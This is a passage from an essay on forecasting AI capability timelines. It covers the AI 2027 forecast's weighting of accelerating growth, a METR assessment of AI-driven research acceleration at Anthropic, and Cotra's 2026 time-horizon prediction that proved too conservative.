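The AI Futures Project took the same approach in the forecast that accompanied its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its simulation drew a growth shape, then a doubling time and other quantities, then a date. The forecasters gave about equal probability to accelerating growth and steady exponential growth, and less to slowing growth. In the accelerating case, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as long as the first. If the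 first takes 4.3 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 43 months and crosses any finite threshold before then. The chance of an early crossing therefore depends largely on the probability the forecasters gave to accelerating growth.

Weights set by judgment can draw on evidence that a growth curve cannot, such as AI's own contribution to AI research, which may speed up growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic, an AI developer, advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Mowshowitz says this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

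The finding justifies more weight on acceleration, but outsiders can't easily tell how much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public case relies partly on a capabilities index that Epoch AI also used in its test for acceleration, so a forecaster who raises the weight once for each study would count some progress twice.

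Cotra's forecast shows how cautious weights set by judgment can be. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 because growth might recently have become faster. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Extending a four-month doubling time from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have given about 46 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had led Cotra to call the forecast much too conservative. The work-week horizon reported in November was at about the 80th percentile, with six weeks of the year left. The range included the outcome, but the median gave the faster trend too little weight.
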